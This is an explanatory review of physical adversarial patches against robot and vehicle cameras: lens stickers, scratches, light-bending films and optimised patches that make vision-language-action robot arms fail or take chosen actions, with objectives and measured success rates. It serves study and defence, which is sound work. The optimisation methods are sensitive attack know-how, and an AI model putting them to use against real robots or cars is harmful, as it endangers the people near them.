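# Physical adversarial patches on robot cameras and the timing of their activation

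## How a printed pattern can mislead a robot's camera

An adversarial patch is a pattern that covers part of an image, with colours an attacker has computed to make a vision model err. The attacker can print it and put it on a table or road sign, or show it on a screen. A robot arm, drone or car that steers by camera may then misread the scene and act on the mistake. Research on these patches began with programs that label photographs, where the only test is whether the label is wrong. A robot, though, acts over many seconds, keeps taking new images and can often recover from a brief mistake, so the harm depends heavily on when the patch takes effect.

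### One cycle of control

In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) attacked simulated robot arms with a typical control cycle. One camera views the whole workspace and another sits on the arm's wrist. A policy, the model that turns camera images into actions, receives an image from each camera, the robot's joint readings and a written instruction. It outputs an action chunk, a short run of actions that the arm carries out before the policy computes the next chunk. In one of the models they used, a chunk holds 32 actions of seven numbers each. The cameras then take new images and the cycle repeats. Engineers call this a closed loop because each action changes the images the cameras take next.

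Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, write the loop in two lines:

$$a_t = f(x_t, l), \qquad s_{t+1} = \mathcal{T}(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the image at time $t$, $l$ the instruction, $f$ the policy and $a_t$ the action. The state of the robot and its surroundings is $s_t$, and $\mathcal{T}$ stands for the physics that turns one state into the next. A patch directly alters only $x_t$, and any changes to the actions and later states follow from that. A wrong action can lead to an unfamiliar view and so to a worse action, but each new image also gives the policy a chance to correct itself. Wang and colleagues found that the arm often corrected small deviations in time in short, tightly constrained tasks, while in long tasks the deviations piled up until the time limit ran out.

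A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a policy that takes images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (Lu, Yu et al., 2025) describes the parts of OpenVLA, a widely studied open model. A vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, and a projector converts these into the form that a language model accepts. The language model combines them with the instruction, and an action head turns the result into a motor command. The patch enters at the vision encoder, and the later parts work from the encoder's output.

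In cars, the path from camera to movement is usually less direct. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes a design that uses cameras alongside lidar, radar and ultrasonic sensors, and sends the list of detected objects to separate planning and control functions. A misread sign has to pass through those functions before it affects how the car moves.

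### From altered pixels to printed objects

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) states the classic problem as finding the smallest change $\delta$ such that $f(x+\delta) \neq f(x)$, so that the altered image gets a different label from the original. Researchers still disagree about why such changes exist. One explanation is that an image has many pixels, and if each changes a little in the direction that favours the wrong answer, the small effects add up. In a toy classifier that the paper uses as an illustration, a shift of 0.5 in every input raises the probability of the wrong class from 12% to 82%. Another explanation is that the training data has gaps.

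The first adversarial examples needed a new calculation for every image, which is of little use against a robot whose view keeps changing. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) showed in *Universal adversarial perturbations* that one fixed pattern can change the label a network gives to most images. They computed a nearly invisible pattern from 10,000 photographs and added it to 50,000 others. This changed the labels of 78% to 94% of them, depending on the network. On networks other than the one it was computed for, the pattern still changed 39% to 74% of the labels.

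That pattern covered every pixel, so an attacker would have needed access to the image data inside the machine. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) instead used a visible pattern that completely replaced one region of the image and left the rest unchanged. Their patch is universal, meaning that the same patch is designed to work across many scenes. In their best-known demonstration, a network labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With a printed sticker of the patch beside the banana, the network labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence.

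Brown and colleagues suggest that the patch works because it is more salient than any real object. An image-labelling network must give one label to a picture with several things in it, so it learns to pick out the most salient. They expected a model that marks every object separately to find a toaster where the patch lies and to label the rest of the picture correctly. A robot policy is closer to the labelling network, since it outputs one course of action for the whole view. Brown and colleagues had little evidence about systems they had not used to calculate the patch. On one such system, a phone app, the patch had some effect, but only when it filled a large part of the picture.

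By then, two other groups had applied adversarial examples to solid objects. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, 3D-printed a turtle with a computed surface texture and photographed it 100 times from varied viewpoints. The network classified it as a rifle in 82 photographs, as another wrong object in 16 and as a turtle in two. It also classified a baseball as an espresso, as intended, in 59 of 100 photographs.

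In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign to make a classifier label it as a different sign. They succeeded in every image taken in the laboratory and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car. They had built the sign classifiers themselves and used images already cropped to the sign. They did not test models that must first find the sign in the street.

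### The objective behind most patches

What made the printed turtle work was a change in the quantity to optimise. Instead of one image, Athalye and colleagues optimised the average result over many random views, a method they named expectation over transformation. Brown and colleagues used a variant for their sticker, and Lu and colleagues pose the problem for robots in the same form. In a common notation it reads:

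$$p^{\star} = \arg\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim X,\; t \sim T}\,\big[\, L\big(f(A(p, x, t)),\, y\big)\,\big]$$

The patch $p$ is a small grid of colours, and $p^{\star}$ is the best one found. The image $x$ is drawn at random from a collection $X$ of scenes. The view $t$, drawn at random from a range $T$, sets the patch's position, scale, angle and lighting. The function $A$ pastes the patch into the image accordingly, and $f$ is the model under attack. The loss $L$ measures how far the model's output is from the correct output $y$. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over these random draws, and $\arg\max$ selects the patch that makes this average largest. The patch's area is usually limited as well, because fooling the model by covering its whole view would prove little.

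The average loss over all images and views can't be computed exactly, so a program draws a batch of them, works out how each colour in the patch should change to raise the loss, changes it a little, and repeats this many times. This is an untargeted attack, which accepts any error. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong output and replaces the loss with a score for closeness to that output.

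Athalye and colleagues found that making an attack work across a wider range of views requires a larger change to the object. The formula also averages over images separately, so it doesn't account for the order in which a robot sees them or which ones it sees at a dangerous moment.

### What the attacker knows

A threat model states what an attacker can know and do. With white-box access, the attacker has the victim model's weights and can calculate directly how each colour affects its output. With black-box access, the attacker lacks the weights but may be able to query the model and learn from its answers. Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, made patches for VLAs this way, using only the predicted actions and a default budget of about 200,000 queries per patch. Alternatively, the attacker can optimise the patch on an accessible model and hope that it transfers to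 the victim. Lu and colleagues found some reason to expect transfer, since a simple linear map from one VLA's internal image features explained about 65% of the variation in another's.

Guesmi and colleagues use "grey-box" for transfer attacks, whereas Wang and colleagues use it for an attacker who can query the victim model and use some of its internal information.

How the patch gets into the image also matters. In digital compositing, software pastes it in, so its colours are exactly as computed. A physical patch has to work despite the changes introduced by the printer, the lighting and the camera.

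### Four places for a pattern

| Place | Access the attacker needs | What decides when the camera sees it |
|---|---|---|
| On the lens | Hands on the camera, once | Nothing further: the pattern is in every image until someone removes it |
| On the robot's body | Hands on the robot, once | The robot's own posture, which brings the marked part into view or hides it |
| In the scene | Entry to the room or roadside, no contact with the robot | The robot's path, the camera's direction and whatever covers the pattern |
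| On a moving carrier or a screen | Control of the carrier or the display | Largely the attacker, as long as there is a line of sight |

*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) covers passive optical attacks at the camera itself. Most other work puts the pattern outside the machine. Gupta and Passerone describe a road-surface patch that imitates dirt and makes a lane-keeping system steer left, and a printed patch on a car's bonnet that hides the car from a detector. They also cover electronic displays that show false pedestrians or speed limits. These displays show fake objects rather than optimised patterns, but they give the attacker the same control over timing. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) adds patterns on clothing and textures projected onto traffic signs.

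The effect of a patch depends a lot on where it is placed in the scene. When Liu and colleagues put one of their patches under the object that the arm had to pick up, one policy completed 35% of its tasks. With the same patch at three other spots on the table, it completed between 76% and 85%. "Universal" describes only a patch's content, so an attacker still has to choose a good place for a universal patch.

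### Counting successes

Tests of patches against VLAs usually run in LIBERO, a simulation benchmark in which a robot arm carries out written instructions. It has four suites of ten tasks each. *When Alignment Fails* (2025) describes Spatial as testing relations between positions, Object as testing whether the arm chooses the right object, Goal as testing different goals, and Long as testing tasks with several stages. A trial fails if the arm has not finished within a set number of steps, which Wang and colleagues put at 220 for Spatial and 520 for Long.

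Without an attacker, current policies score close to the maximum on the benchmark. *An Action Is Worth One Patch* (2026), which is about policy design, not attacks, reports 98.4% success for its own model and 99.6% for the best model it lists. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) describes a harder version, LIBERO-Plus, which varies the camera pose, the robot's state, the wording, lighting, background, sensor noise and layout. On LIBERO-Plus, the 98.4% model, trained on the original data, succeeds 80.2% of the time. Ordinary variation alone makes it fail about one time in five, so some failures attributed to a patch may come from this general fragility.

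The task success rate is the share of trials in which the robot completes its task. It is easy to confuse with the attack success rate, the share in which the attacker achieves the stated goal. That goal differs between studies. Brown and colleagues aimed to produce the label "toaster". Wang and colleagues count any failed task, and *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports the same quantity as a failure rate.

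That definition can count an attack as successful even when there was no attack. Han and colleagues also use it, and they report an attack success rate for OpenVLA of 23.5% with no patch and 39.5% with a harmless picture in the patch's place. Their own black-box patch reached 86.0%, which is clearly a real effect, but a rival black-box method reached 42.3%, barely more than the harmless picture. Han and colleagues also measure the share of steps in which the robot does what the attacker chose, to distinguish control from disruption.

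Liu and colleagues ran a similar check with a patch of random colours, which cut one policy's task success from 95.5% to 62.25% and another's only from 99% to 92.25%. Any study without such a control is hard to interpret, because even a random patch can lower success.

Real robots fail more often than simulated ones, even without a patch. Wang and colleagues printed a patch and ran each of two tasks on a physical arm 50 times with the patch and 50 times without it. Task success fell from 72% to 12% in one task and from 58% to 8% in the other. Counting every failure with the patch as a successful attack would give attack success rates of 88% and 92%, but the arm had failed 28% and 42% of the time without any patch.

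### Why the moment matters

A pattern does harm only if the camera sees it, it changes the model's output, and the error happens when a wrong action has consequences. The 84.8% that Eykholt and colleagues measured is a share of video frames. It covers the first two conditions but doesn't show whether a car would have driven past the stop sign. *Beyond Crash* (2026), a paper on attacks against autonomous vehicles, calls for tests that measure effects over time and on the vehicle's driving, as well as frame-by-frame accuracy.

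A patch in view must also fill enough of the image to have a large effect. In a white-box test on OpenVLA, Han and colleagues varied the share of the image that their patch filled. The effect was modest at 1% or less, but 77% of trials failed at 2% and 99% failed at 5%. A printed patch of fixed size can cross that range as the camera moves closer.

Action chunks make the timing coarser. A pattern that appears just after the cameras capture their images has no effect until the next capture, while one visible at the instant of capture can spoil the whole chunk, even if it disappears a moment later.

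The effect can also end when the pattern leaves the camera's view. Han and colleagues had a real robot arm put a slice of bread into a basket. The arm stopped when they brought the printed patch into view, resumed when they took it away, and stopped again when they brought it back. Such a halt delays a kitchen robot, but a car that loses its steering for as long may stay safe on an empty straight road and crash in a bend.

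A pattern that never moves can still take effect partway through a task. In tasks with two objects, Liu and colleagues placed a patch under the second object before the trial began. Nearly all trials failed, but in 253 of the 290 failures with one of their patches, the arm had first handled the other object correctly. They take this as evidence that an attacker can choose which object the robot fails on. That choice also affected when the robot failed, since most failures came after the arm had turned to the second object.

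## Patterns placed on the camera lens

A pattern on the lens appears in every image, so the attacker doesn't have to guess where the robot will look. But the lens blurs away nearly all of the pattern's fine detail.

### Blur and blending

A camera focused on a road or a table brings the light from each distant point together at a single point on its sensor, but it can't do this for something touching the lens. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* explains that light from a point that close spreads into a large blurred disc on the sensor, called the circle of confusion. The discs from neighbouring points of a printed pattern overlap, so sharp lines and small squares merge into soft blobs of colour.

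The blobs are also translucent. Light from each point in the scene enters across the whole lens opening, so a small dot on the glass blocks only part of it. The rest reaches the sensor, along with some light from the dot itself. A smaller dot blocks less light, but the blur stays almost as wide because its width depends mainly on the lens. In *Adversarial camera stickers*, Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) observed that below a certain size, shrinking a printed dot made its spot in the image fainter but no smaller.

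They model the mixture with alpha blending, a standard formula from computer graphics:

$$\text{new pixel} = (1-\alpha)\times\text{old pixel} + \alpha\times\text{dot colour}$$

The opacity $\alpha$ lies between 0 (invisible) and 1 (solid). If $\alpha = 0.3$, a dot with the value 50 changes a bright pixel from 200, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, to 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 50 = 155. The same dot raises a dark pixel from 20 to 29. Both pixels move towards the dot's colour, and the difference between them shrinks from 180 to 126. In a colour image, the same calculation applies to red, green and blue separately.

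Opacity is highest at the centre of a dot and fades towards the edge. Li and colleagues write this as

$$\alpha = \alpha_{\max}\, e^{-(\rho^2/r^2)^{\beta}}$$

where $\rho$ is the distance from the dot's centre, $r$ its nominal radius, and $\beta$ sets how abruptly the edge fades. With $\alpha_{\max} = 0.3$ and $\beta = 1$, opacity is 0.3 at the centre, about 0.11 at a distance of $r$, and below 0.01 at twice that distance.

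The optics and the printer largely fix most of these quantities, so the attacker can't choose them. Li and colleagues first photographed real dots and fitted the formula to them. They then had to optimise only the position of each dot and its colour, which they picked from ten options. Each dot has two coordinates and a colour, so six dots involve 18 choices. Optimising every pixel of the same 224 × 224 image would involve adjusting about 150,000 numbers.

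### The first camera stickers

The attackers in this 2019 work targeted ResNet-50, a widely used image-labelling network, and had its weights. They wanted to make the network give every object of one kind a particular wrong label, from any angle or distance, without touching the object. With the dots digitally added to test photographs, the network labelled 48% of keyboards correctly, down from 85%, and labelled 36% "mouse". For street signs, correct labels fell from 64% to 32%, and 34% were labelled "guitar pick".

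Li and colleagues then put printed stickers on a real camera and filmed five combinations of object and target label, with 1,000 frames for each. The network gave the attacker's chosen label in 43% to 61% of the frames, depending on the combination, and in about 52% on average. It gave the correct label in 27%. They report no figures for the same scenes without a sticker, so it's unclear how much the sticker reduced accuracy. The rate of the chosen label is better evidence of the sticker's effect, because the network gave that label in 0% of the test photographs without dots.

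The attack did better on a real camera than in software, probably in part because each video showed one object, while the test photographs showed many different keyboards and signs.

More dots made the attack stronger. In the digital keyboard test, the rate of "mouse" labels rose from 27.9% with one dot to 49.6% with ten. On the real camera, Li and colleagues stopped at six so that the dots would stay inconspicuous. They also tried a digital pattern that didn't have to be printable or hard to notice, and it caused 83% of street signs to be labeled "projector", so the physical constraints weakened the attack considerably.

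### Hiding one kind of object

Li and colleagues didn't measure what a sticker did to objects other than its target. This matters because the owner of a robot that misreads everything will soon take it out of service. In *The Translucent Patch* (2021), Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues tried to hide stop signs from an object detector while still letting it detect other objects. A detector draws a box around each object and attaches a label and a confidence score. It evaluates thousands of candidate boxes per image, and the pattern has to suppress every box that would reveal the sign.

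Their patch consisted of eight translucent ovals. A program adjusted the ovals to make this sum as small as possible:

$$\ell = w_1\,\ell_{\text{sign}} + w_2\,\ell_{\text{box}} + w_3\,\ell_{\text{others}} + w_4\,\ell_{\text{print}}$$

$\ell_{\text{sign}}$ is the detector's confidence that a stop sign is present, and $\ell_{\text{box}}$ measures how well the predicted box fits the real sign. $\ell_{\text{others}}$ grows when the confidence for any other object changes, and $\ell_{\text{print}}$ grows when a colour is hard to print. The weights $w$ set the balance between hiding stop signs, leaving the detection of other objects unchanged and using printable colours.

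For the physical test, Zolfi and colleagues put the patch on a webcam's lens and filmed a computer screen playing driving videos. The detector was YOLOv5, and they again had full access to its weights. They counted an object as missed if the detector found it through the clean lens but not through the patch.

| Film on the lens | Stop signs missed | Other objects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised patch | 42.27% | 21.54% |
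| Eight random shapes | 20.57% | 19.27% |
| Plain red | 93.3% | 82.7% |
| Plain cyan | 98.9% | 81.6% |

The most informative comparison is with the random shapes. Eight unoptimised blobs on the lens hid about a fifth of all objects, including stop signs. Optimisation raised that share by about 22 percentage points for stop signs but only two for other objects, so the patch was selective. The plain films hid far more signs, but they also made the detector miss nearly everything else. In digital tests, adding more shapes or increasing their opacity likewise hid more signs and more of everything else.

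The patch also worked on detectors other than YOLOv5. In the digital test, it cut YOLOv5's average precision for stop signs from 95% to 53%. Average precision combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are right. The same patch cut the score from 94% to 55% on Faster R-CNN, which has a different design, and from 82% to 57% on the older YOLOv2. Zolfi and colleagues report no results for random shapes on those two detectors, so it is unclear how much of the drop any set of blobs would have caused.

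In the physical test, the detector eventually found the stop sign in most scenes, but very late. A car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres per second, so a sign detected at 50 metres leaves 3.6 seconds to respond, and one detected at 10 metres leaves 0.7 seconds. A count of missed signs doesn't capture this delay. Although the patch was on the lens throughout, the danger was in the last stretch before the junction.

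Zolfi and colleagues also put plain coloured films on the front camera of a Tesla Model X. With a red film, the car's driver-assistance system didn't detect a stop sign. With a cyan film, the car's screen showed a red traffic light as green. They gave no success rate for this demonstration, which covered what the system recognised but not how the car drove.

### A single strip, found without the model's weights

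Tiliwalidi, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Camera Patch*, replaced the set of dots with one translucent strip across the lens. Their attack was black-box, meaning the search used only the detector's labels and confidence scores. They attacked a version of YOLOv5 that they had trained on Chinese traffic signs, and filmed signs with a phone. They define attack success as the share of signs that the detector recognises without the strip and misses or mislabels with it.

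The success rate indoors, with printed signs, was 78% across 1,630 frames in one set-up and 96% across 4,772 frames in another. The paper gives both 83% and 88% for the outdoor test, which used real road signs and 2,624 frames. These rates are much higher than those for the earlier stickers, but the two are hard to compare for several reasons.

The search fits the strip to a single image, so the strip isn't a universal patch, and a moving car's camera would capture scenes it wasn't designed for. Tiliwalidi and colleagues report no trials with a randomly chosen strip and no numerical results for other objects. They found that colour made little difference, and that three other detectors failed on every outdoor frame that had already fooled YOLOv5. They attribute these failures to the strength of the perturbation. The findings are consistent with the strip working largely by obscuring the sign,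 but a test with random strips would be needed to settle this.

The earlier attacks' rates, which they compare with their own, also measure different things. The 73.26% they list for the camera sticker of Li and colleagues matches the share of video frames in which ResNet-50 gave any wrong label. The 42.27% for the translucent patch is the share of stop signs that went undetected when shown on a computer screen. The strip's higher rate therefore doesn't establish that it is the stronger attack.

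Success also varied with distance, with no clear trend. In the weaker indoor set-up it was 93% at 5.8 metres, 45% at 7.0 metres and 89% at 8.2 metres. A car approaching a sign passes through all of these distances, so a planner that stores detections from earlier frames might still respond to the sign if the attack fails in a few of them.

### Later work: colour films, scratches and bent light

These three attacks are now mainly of historical interest. They targeted image classifiers and detectors from 2020 or earlier, and research on camera-side attacks has since moved to other materials and tasks. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) describes a coloured film between the lens and the target as closely related to the camera sticker. Guesmi and colleagues use stickers with raindrop-like patterns, which could be mistaken for real raindrops on a wet day. Other work has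 targeted models that estimate distance from a single image. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* reviews one case in which an extra optical element in front of the camera shifted the estimated distance by 2.7 metres.

*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* studies small scratches on the lens or its protective cover. A scratch has almost no visible effect until a compact bright light, such as a headlight, shines on it and spreads into a streak across the image. The light triggers the attack and comes from the scene, unlike in attacks where someone sends light into the camera. On images from a driving dataset, optimised scratches made distance models place vehicles up to 32% closer or 36% farther away than before. Random scratches shifted the average estimate by less than 8%. Object detectors that also estimate distance were more resistant, with shifts of at most 8.5%.

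An attacker has to make the scratch before knowing which cars the camera will film. In scenes and with vehicles not used in the optimisation, the scratches kept 24% to 92% of their effect, depending on the model, the time of day and the direction of the error. This held only for vehicles at distances and angles similar to those in the optimisation.

In the physical tests, a car drove towards two cameras, one with a scratched cover and one with a clean cover. The error was largest when the car was about 20 metres away, which one model estimated as roughly 26 metres. The attack was useful at distances of about 15 to 30 metres, a stretch that a car approaching at 50 km/h covers in about a second. With the headlights off, the same scratched cover changed the average distance estimate by 0.1% for one model and 1.6% for the other. A permanent mark on the lens can therefore be active only briefly,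 at times that depend on the traffic.

A different kind of film changes the direction of the view. *Perspective-Shift Attacks Against Optical Perception Sensors* (USENIX, *VehicleSec '26 Technical Sessions*, 2026), by Calipari, Kühr and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich, won the best paper award at a vehicle security workshop in August 2026. The researchers covered cameras and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, with a transparent film that bends light by a fixed angle. The sensor then captures a view off to one side, while the software still processes the data as if the sensor pointed straight ahead.

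A 20° shift makes an object 20 metres away appear about 7 metres from its true position, roughly two lanes over. The Munich team found that such a shift significantly impaired both camera-based lane detection and lidar odometry, which estimates a vehicle's own movement from successive scans. They warn that the vehicle could enter the opposite lane as a result. They tested the attack in simulation, in the laboratory and on an autonomous research vehicle.

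The film differs from a typical adversarial patch because it carries no pattern and exploits no quirk of a trained network. Object detectors still recognised objects with almost the same confidence, but put them in the wrong places. This makes the attack hard to detect with any monitor that relies on falling confidence. The team proposes looking instead for physical traces of the film in the sensor data and for contradictions in the vehicle's perceived scene.

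### What the attacker gains and gives up

A pattern on the lens keeps its size, shape and place in the image as the robot moves, unlike a patch on a wall. The scene behind it changes, so the optimisation has to average over objects in many positions instead of over views of the patch. One sticker can change how the robot perceives every object of a given kind, wherever the robot goes. However, it affects only the robot that carries it, while a roadside patch can affect every passing car.

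The main barrier to these attacks is physical access. *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* (Laskov, 2026) points out that the cameras and lidar on autonomous cars can be reached from outside the vehicle, and that owners rarely check them for tape. Zolfi and colleagues suggest that an attacker might get to the lens through the supply chain. If a robot arm is in a locked workshop, anyone who can touch its camera can probably also do simpler damage, such as turning or covering it. A sticker makes most sense for an attacker who wants the fault to go unnoticed for a while.

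Researchers disagree about how long a sticker would go unnoticed. Li and colleagues expected anyone viewing the camera's images to mistake the blobs for dust. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* argues that a sticker is conspicuous, because it marks every frame and nobody who finds a strange adhesive sheet on a lens will think it harmless. The two views partly concern different observers, one looking at the images and the other at the camera. Routine inspection or an automatic check for a blocked lens would help the defender. A scratch is harder than a sticker to distinguish from ordinary wear.

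A pattern on the lens is always active, which is also a drawback for the attacker. The random shapes in the test by Zolfi and colleagues hid about a fifth of all objects, and the optimised patch hid about the same share of the objects it was supposed to spare. Those errors would occur on every trip, often when they do no harm, and each one gives the operator a reason to look at the camera. The attacker can control the timing only through the pattern's design. A sticker that mainly hides stop signs does most of its harm at junctions, and a scratch that needs headlights to work does its harm at night.

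### No known test on a learned robot policy

*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* reviews camera-side attacks on classifiers, object detectors and models that estimate distance, but none on a learned robot policy. The Tesla demonstration and the Munich research vehicle come closest, but both involve driving systems with separate functions for recognising the scene and planning the route. It is therefore an open question whether a few soft blobs could make a vision-language-action model fail or steer it towards a chosen action.

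There are reasons to expect a sticker on the lens to affect a robot policy. The blending formula works for any model that takes images, and an attacker with the policy's weights could optimize the pattern to produce a wrong action instead of a wrong label. A sticker would also keep clean images from reaching the policy, and such images let the robot arm in the test by Han and colleagues resume its task.

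A pattern on the lens may still fail to disrupt the robot's task. The policy can correct its course between action chunks. If a light-bending film shifts the gripper and the cup by a similar amount in the image, the policy may still bring them together. On an arm with two cameras, a sticker on one lens does not affect the other camera's view.

A second camera does not guarantee protection, however. A stereo camera works out distance by matching two images point by point, so a streak in one of them can spoil the result. In a test of the scratch attack, marking only one lens of a commercial stereo camera made it report a surface about 2 metres away when the real one was 21 metres away. A policy learns from data how to combine its cameras, and only a test would show whether it relies on the clean view when the other is wrong.

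## Patches designed against robot arms

Since 2024, researchers have tested many patches on learned robot policies, placing the pattern in the scene or on the robot instead of on the lens. The attacker's objective differs from that of earlier patches because a policy outputs movements, and a slightly wrong movement often does no harm. Most of the tests ran in LIBERO, where software pasted the patch into every camera image from the first step to the last, so they measure how much damage a patch can do when it is always active.

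### From wrong labels to wrong movements

At each step, OpenVLA outputs seven numbers. Three set how far the gripper moves along each axis, three set how it rotates, and one opens or closes it. Its language model can only output tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so the designers divided each number's range into 256 equal bins, and the model outputs one bin for each number.

*Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) explains why the older objective from image labelling, making the correct label unlikely, is a poor fit for a model that chooses among 256 movement bins. The objective ignores how far the wrong bin is from the correct one. Neighbouring bins differ by only about 0.007, so a patch could push the model into the wrong bin at every step while the arm moved almost exactly as before.

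They measure that amount with the normalised action discrepancy, which is the error as a share of the largest possible error. If an output can range from −1 to 1 and its correct value is 0.2, the largest possible error is 1.2. An output of 0.5 then has a discrepancy of 0.3/1.2, or 25%.

### Larger errors, wrong directions and chosen actions

Wang and colleagues defined three objectives. The largest-error objective pushes each number towards whichever end of its range is farther from the correct value. A program adjusts the patch to make this sum as small as possible:

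$$\ell_{\text{error}} = \sum_i \left(\bar{y}_i - y_i^{\text{far}}\right)^2, \qquad \bar{y}_i = \sum_b P_i(b)\, v_b$$

Here $y_i^{\text{far}}$ is the far end of the range for number $i$, $P_i(b)$ is the probability the model gives to bin $b$, and $v_b$ is that bin's value on a scale from 0 to 1. The average $\bar{y}_i$ changes smoothly as the patch changes, while the chosen bin changes in jumps. If the correct value is 0.3, the far end is 1. A model that gives 90% to 0.3 and 10% to 0.5 has an average of 0.32, and the program changes the patch's colours to bring this average closer to 1.

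The wrong-direction objective treats the three movement numbers as an arrow in space. It compares the arrow under attack, $\hat{p}$, with the correct arrow $p$:

$$\ell_{\text{direction}} = \alpha \cos(\hat{p}, p) + \frac{\beta}{\lVert \hat{p} - p \rVert}$$

The cosine falls from 1 to −1 as the arrow turns from the correct direction to the opposite one. The second term shrinks as the tips of the two arrows move apart, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight the two terms. The chosen-action objective is simpler because it only raises the probability of an action the attacker has picked. In the main tests, the researchers picked zero for one or more of the seven numbers, which should stop the arm from moving or turning in the corresponding directions.

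The patches covered 5% of the image and hid no objects. Versions of OpenVLA fine-tuned on LIBERO completed an average of 76.5% of tasks across the four suites without a patch and 71.7% with a patch of random colours. They completed none with the best largest-error patch and 10.3% with the wrong-direction patch.

However, the reused label objective left a success rate below 1%, so these figures don't show that an attacker needs an objective made for robots. The objective made for robots did produce larger errors. When the attack targeted the first movement number, the average discrepancy was 21% for the largest-error patch and 14% for the label patch.

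The attack also worked when the attacker had less suitable material. The researchers computed a second set of patches on the original OpenVLA, using recordings of real robots, and tested them in simulation on the fine-tuned versions. Between 21% and 26% of tasks still succeeded with the label patches, 0% to 3% with the largest-error patches, and 29% with the wrong-direction patch. The wrong-direction objective was therefore less effective than the label objective in both tests. With a printed patch on a real arm, about 43% of otherwise successful trials failed.

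When a patch is designed to force a chosen action, the failure rate depends on which number in that action the attacker sets to zero. Stopping movement along any one axis made at least 99% of simulated tasks fail. Stopping one of the rotations made only 68% fail, and Wang and colleagues attribute this to many tasks not needing that rotation. With targets other than zero, 74% to 88% of tasks failed. These rates don't show whether the arm did what the attacker chose.

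### Disturbing what the policy sees

All three objectives require access to the whole model and knowledge of how its outputs become movements. EDPA, the attack in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, needs only the encoders that turn the image and the instruction into lists of numbers called embeddings. The image encoder produces one embedding for each small tile of the image, and the language encoder produces one for each word or part of a word.

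One half of the EDPA objective pushes the embedding of each tile away from what it would be without the patch. The other half changes how closely the tiles match the words:

$$\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left|\cos(p_i, w_j) - \cos(p'_i, w_j)\right|$$

Here $p_i$ and $p'_i$ are the embeddings of tile $i$ (of $N$) without and with the patch, and $w_j$ is the embedding of word $j$ (of $M$). If the similarity between the tile with the bowl and the word "bowl" is 0.3 before the attack and 0.1 after it, that pair contributes 0.2 to the objective. The objective doesn't include the robot's actions, so the attacker relies on the rest of the model to turn disturbed embeddings into bad movements.

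The EDPA researchers tried it on OpenVLA and two newer policies. OpenVLA-OFT is a version of OpenVLA with an improved fine-tuning method, and π0 is a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. Both newer policies use a wrist camera as well as the main one, and the researchers pasted a separate patch into each view. Each patch again covered 5% of its image. Average task success over the four suites was:

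| Policy | No patch | Random patch | EDPA patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 74.7% | 53.3% | 0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.2% | 85.7% | 35.2% |
| π0 | 85.4% | 80.6% | 53.9% |

The random patch lowered OpenVLA's performance by 21 percentage points here, but a same-sized patch lowered it by only five in the test by Wang and colleagues (2024). Position probably explains the difference, because Wang and colleagues placed the patch where it hid nothing, while the EDPA paper acknowledges that its patches may sometimes cover an important object. If so, any pattern in the same place would have caused part of OpenVLA's fall to zero.

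Both teams noticed that their patches looked like parts of a robot arm. The EDPA researchers suspect that the image encoders have overfitted to the look of the arm, which fills much of nearly every training image from a fixed camera. If so, training on wrist-camera images may have helped the newer policies hold up better. π0 had these images from the start and OpenVLA-OFT only in fine-tuning, which would explain why π0 did best. This evidence is indirect, because the three policies differ in many other ways, including how they produce actions.

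### A patch computed for unknown victims

Lu and colleagues designed their method, UPA-RFAS, for transfer from an accessible model, the surrogate, to a victim that the attacker can't even query. It also disturbs image features. They justify this with the linear map that they found between the features of two VLAs. If $A$ is that map, a change $\Delta z$ in the surrogate's features produces a change $\Delta g$ in the victim's features of at least

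$$\lVert \Delta g \rVert \;\geq\; \sigma_{\min}(A)\,\lVert \Delta z \rVert - \varepsilon$$

where $\sigma_{\min}(A)$ is the smallest factor by which the map stretches any direction, and $\varepsilon$ limits the part of the change that the map misses. A large enough disturbance of the surrogate must then disturb the victim too.

The bound is useful only if $\sigma_{\min}$ is well above zero and $\varepsilon$ is small. Lu and colleagues found that the two models agree closely in their strongest shared directions, but $\sigma_{\min}$ depends on the weakest one. The map is also far from exact, so $\varepsilon$ may not be small. The bound gives a reason to try the method but doesn't guarantee transfer.

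UPA-RFAS adds two terms specific to VLAs. The attention term rewards a patch for attracting the language model's attention weights, which determine how much each word draws on each part of the image. The meaning term pulls the patch's embedding towards common robot phrases such as "pick up" and "left", and away from the actual instruction. During optimisation, the program also makes tiny changes to each image that work against the patch, so that the patch has to succeed under harder conditions.

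Lu and colleagues removed these parts one at a time in a transfer test on OpenVLA-OFT. The model completed 61.5% of tasks under the full attack, 85.75% without the feature objective, 62.5% without the attention term and 63.5% without the meaning term. Each figure comes from 400 trials, so chance could easily shift it by two or three points. The two VLA-specific terms may have contributed little or nothing in this test.

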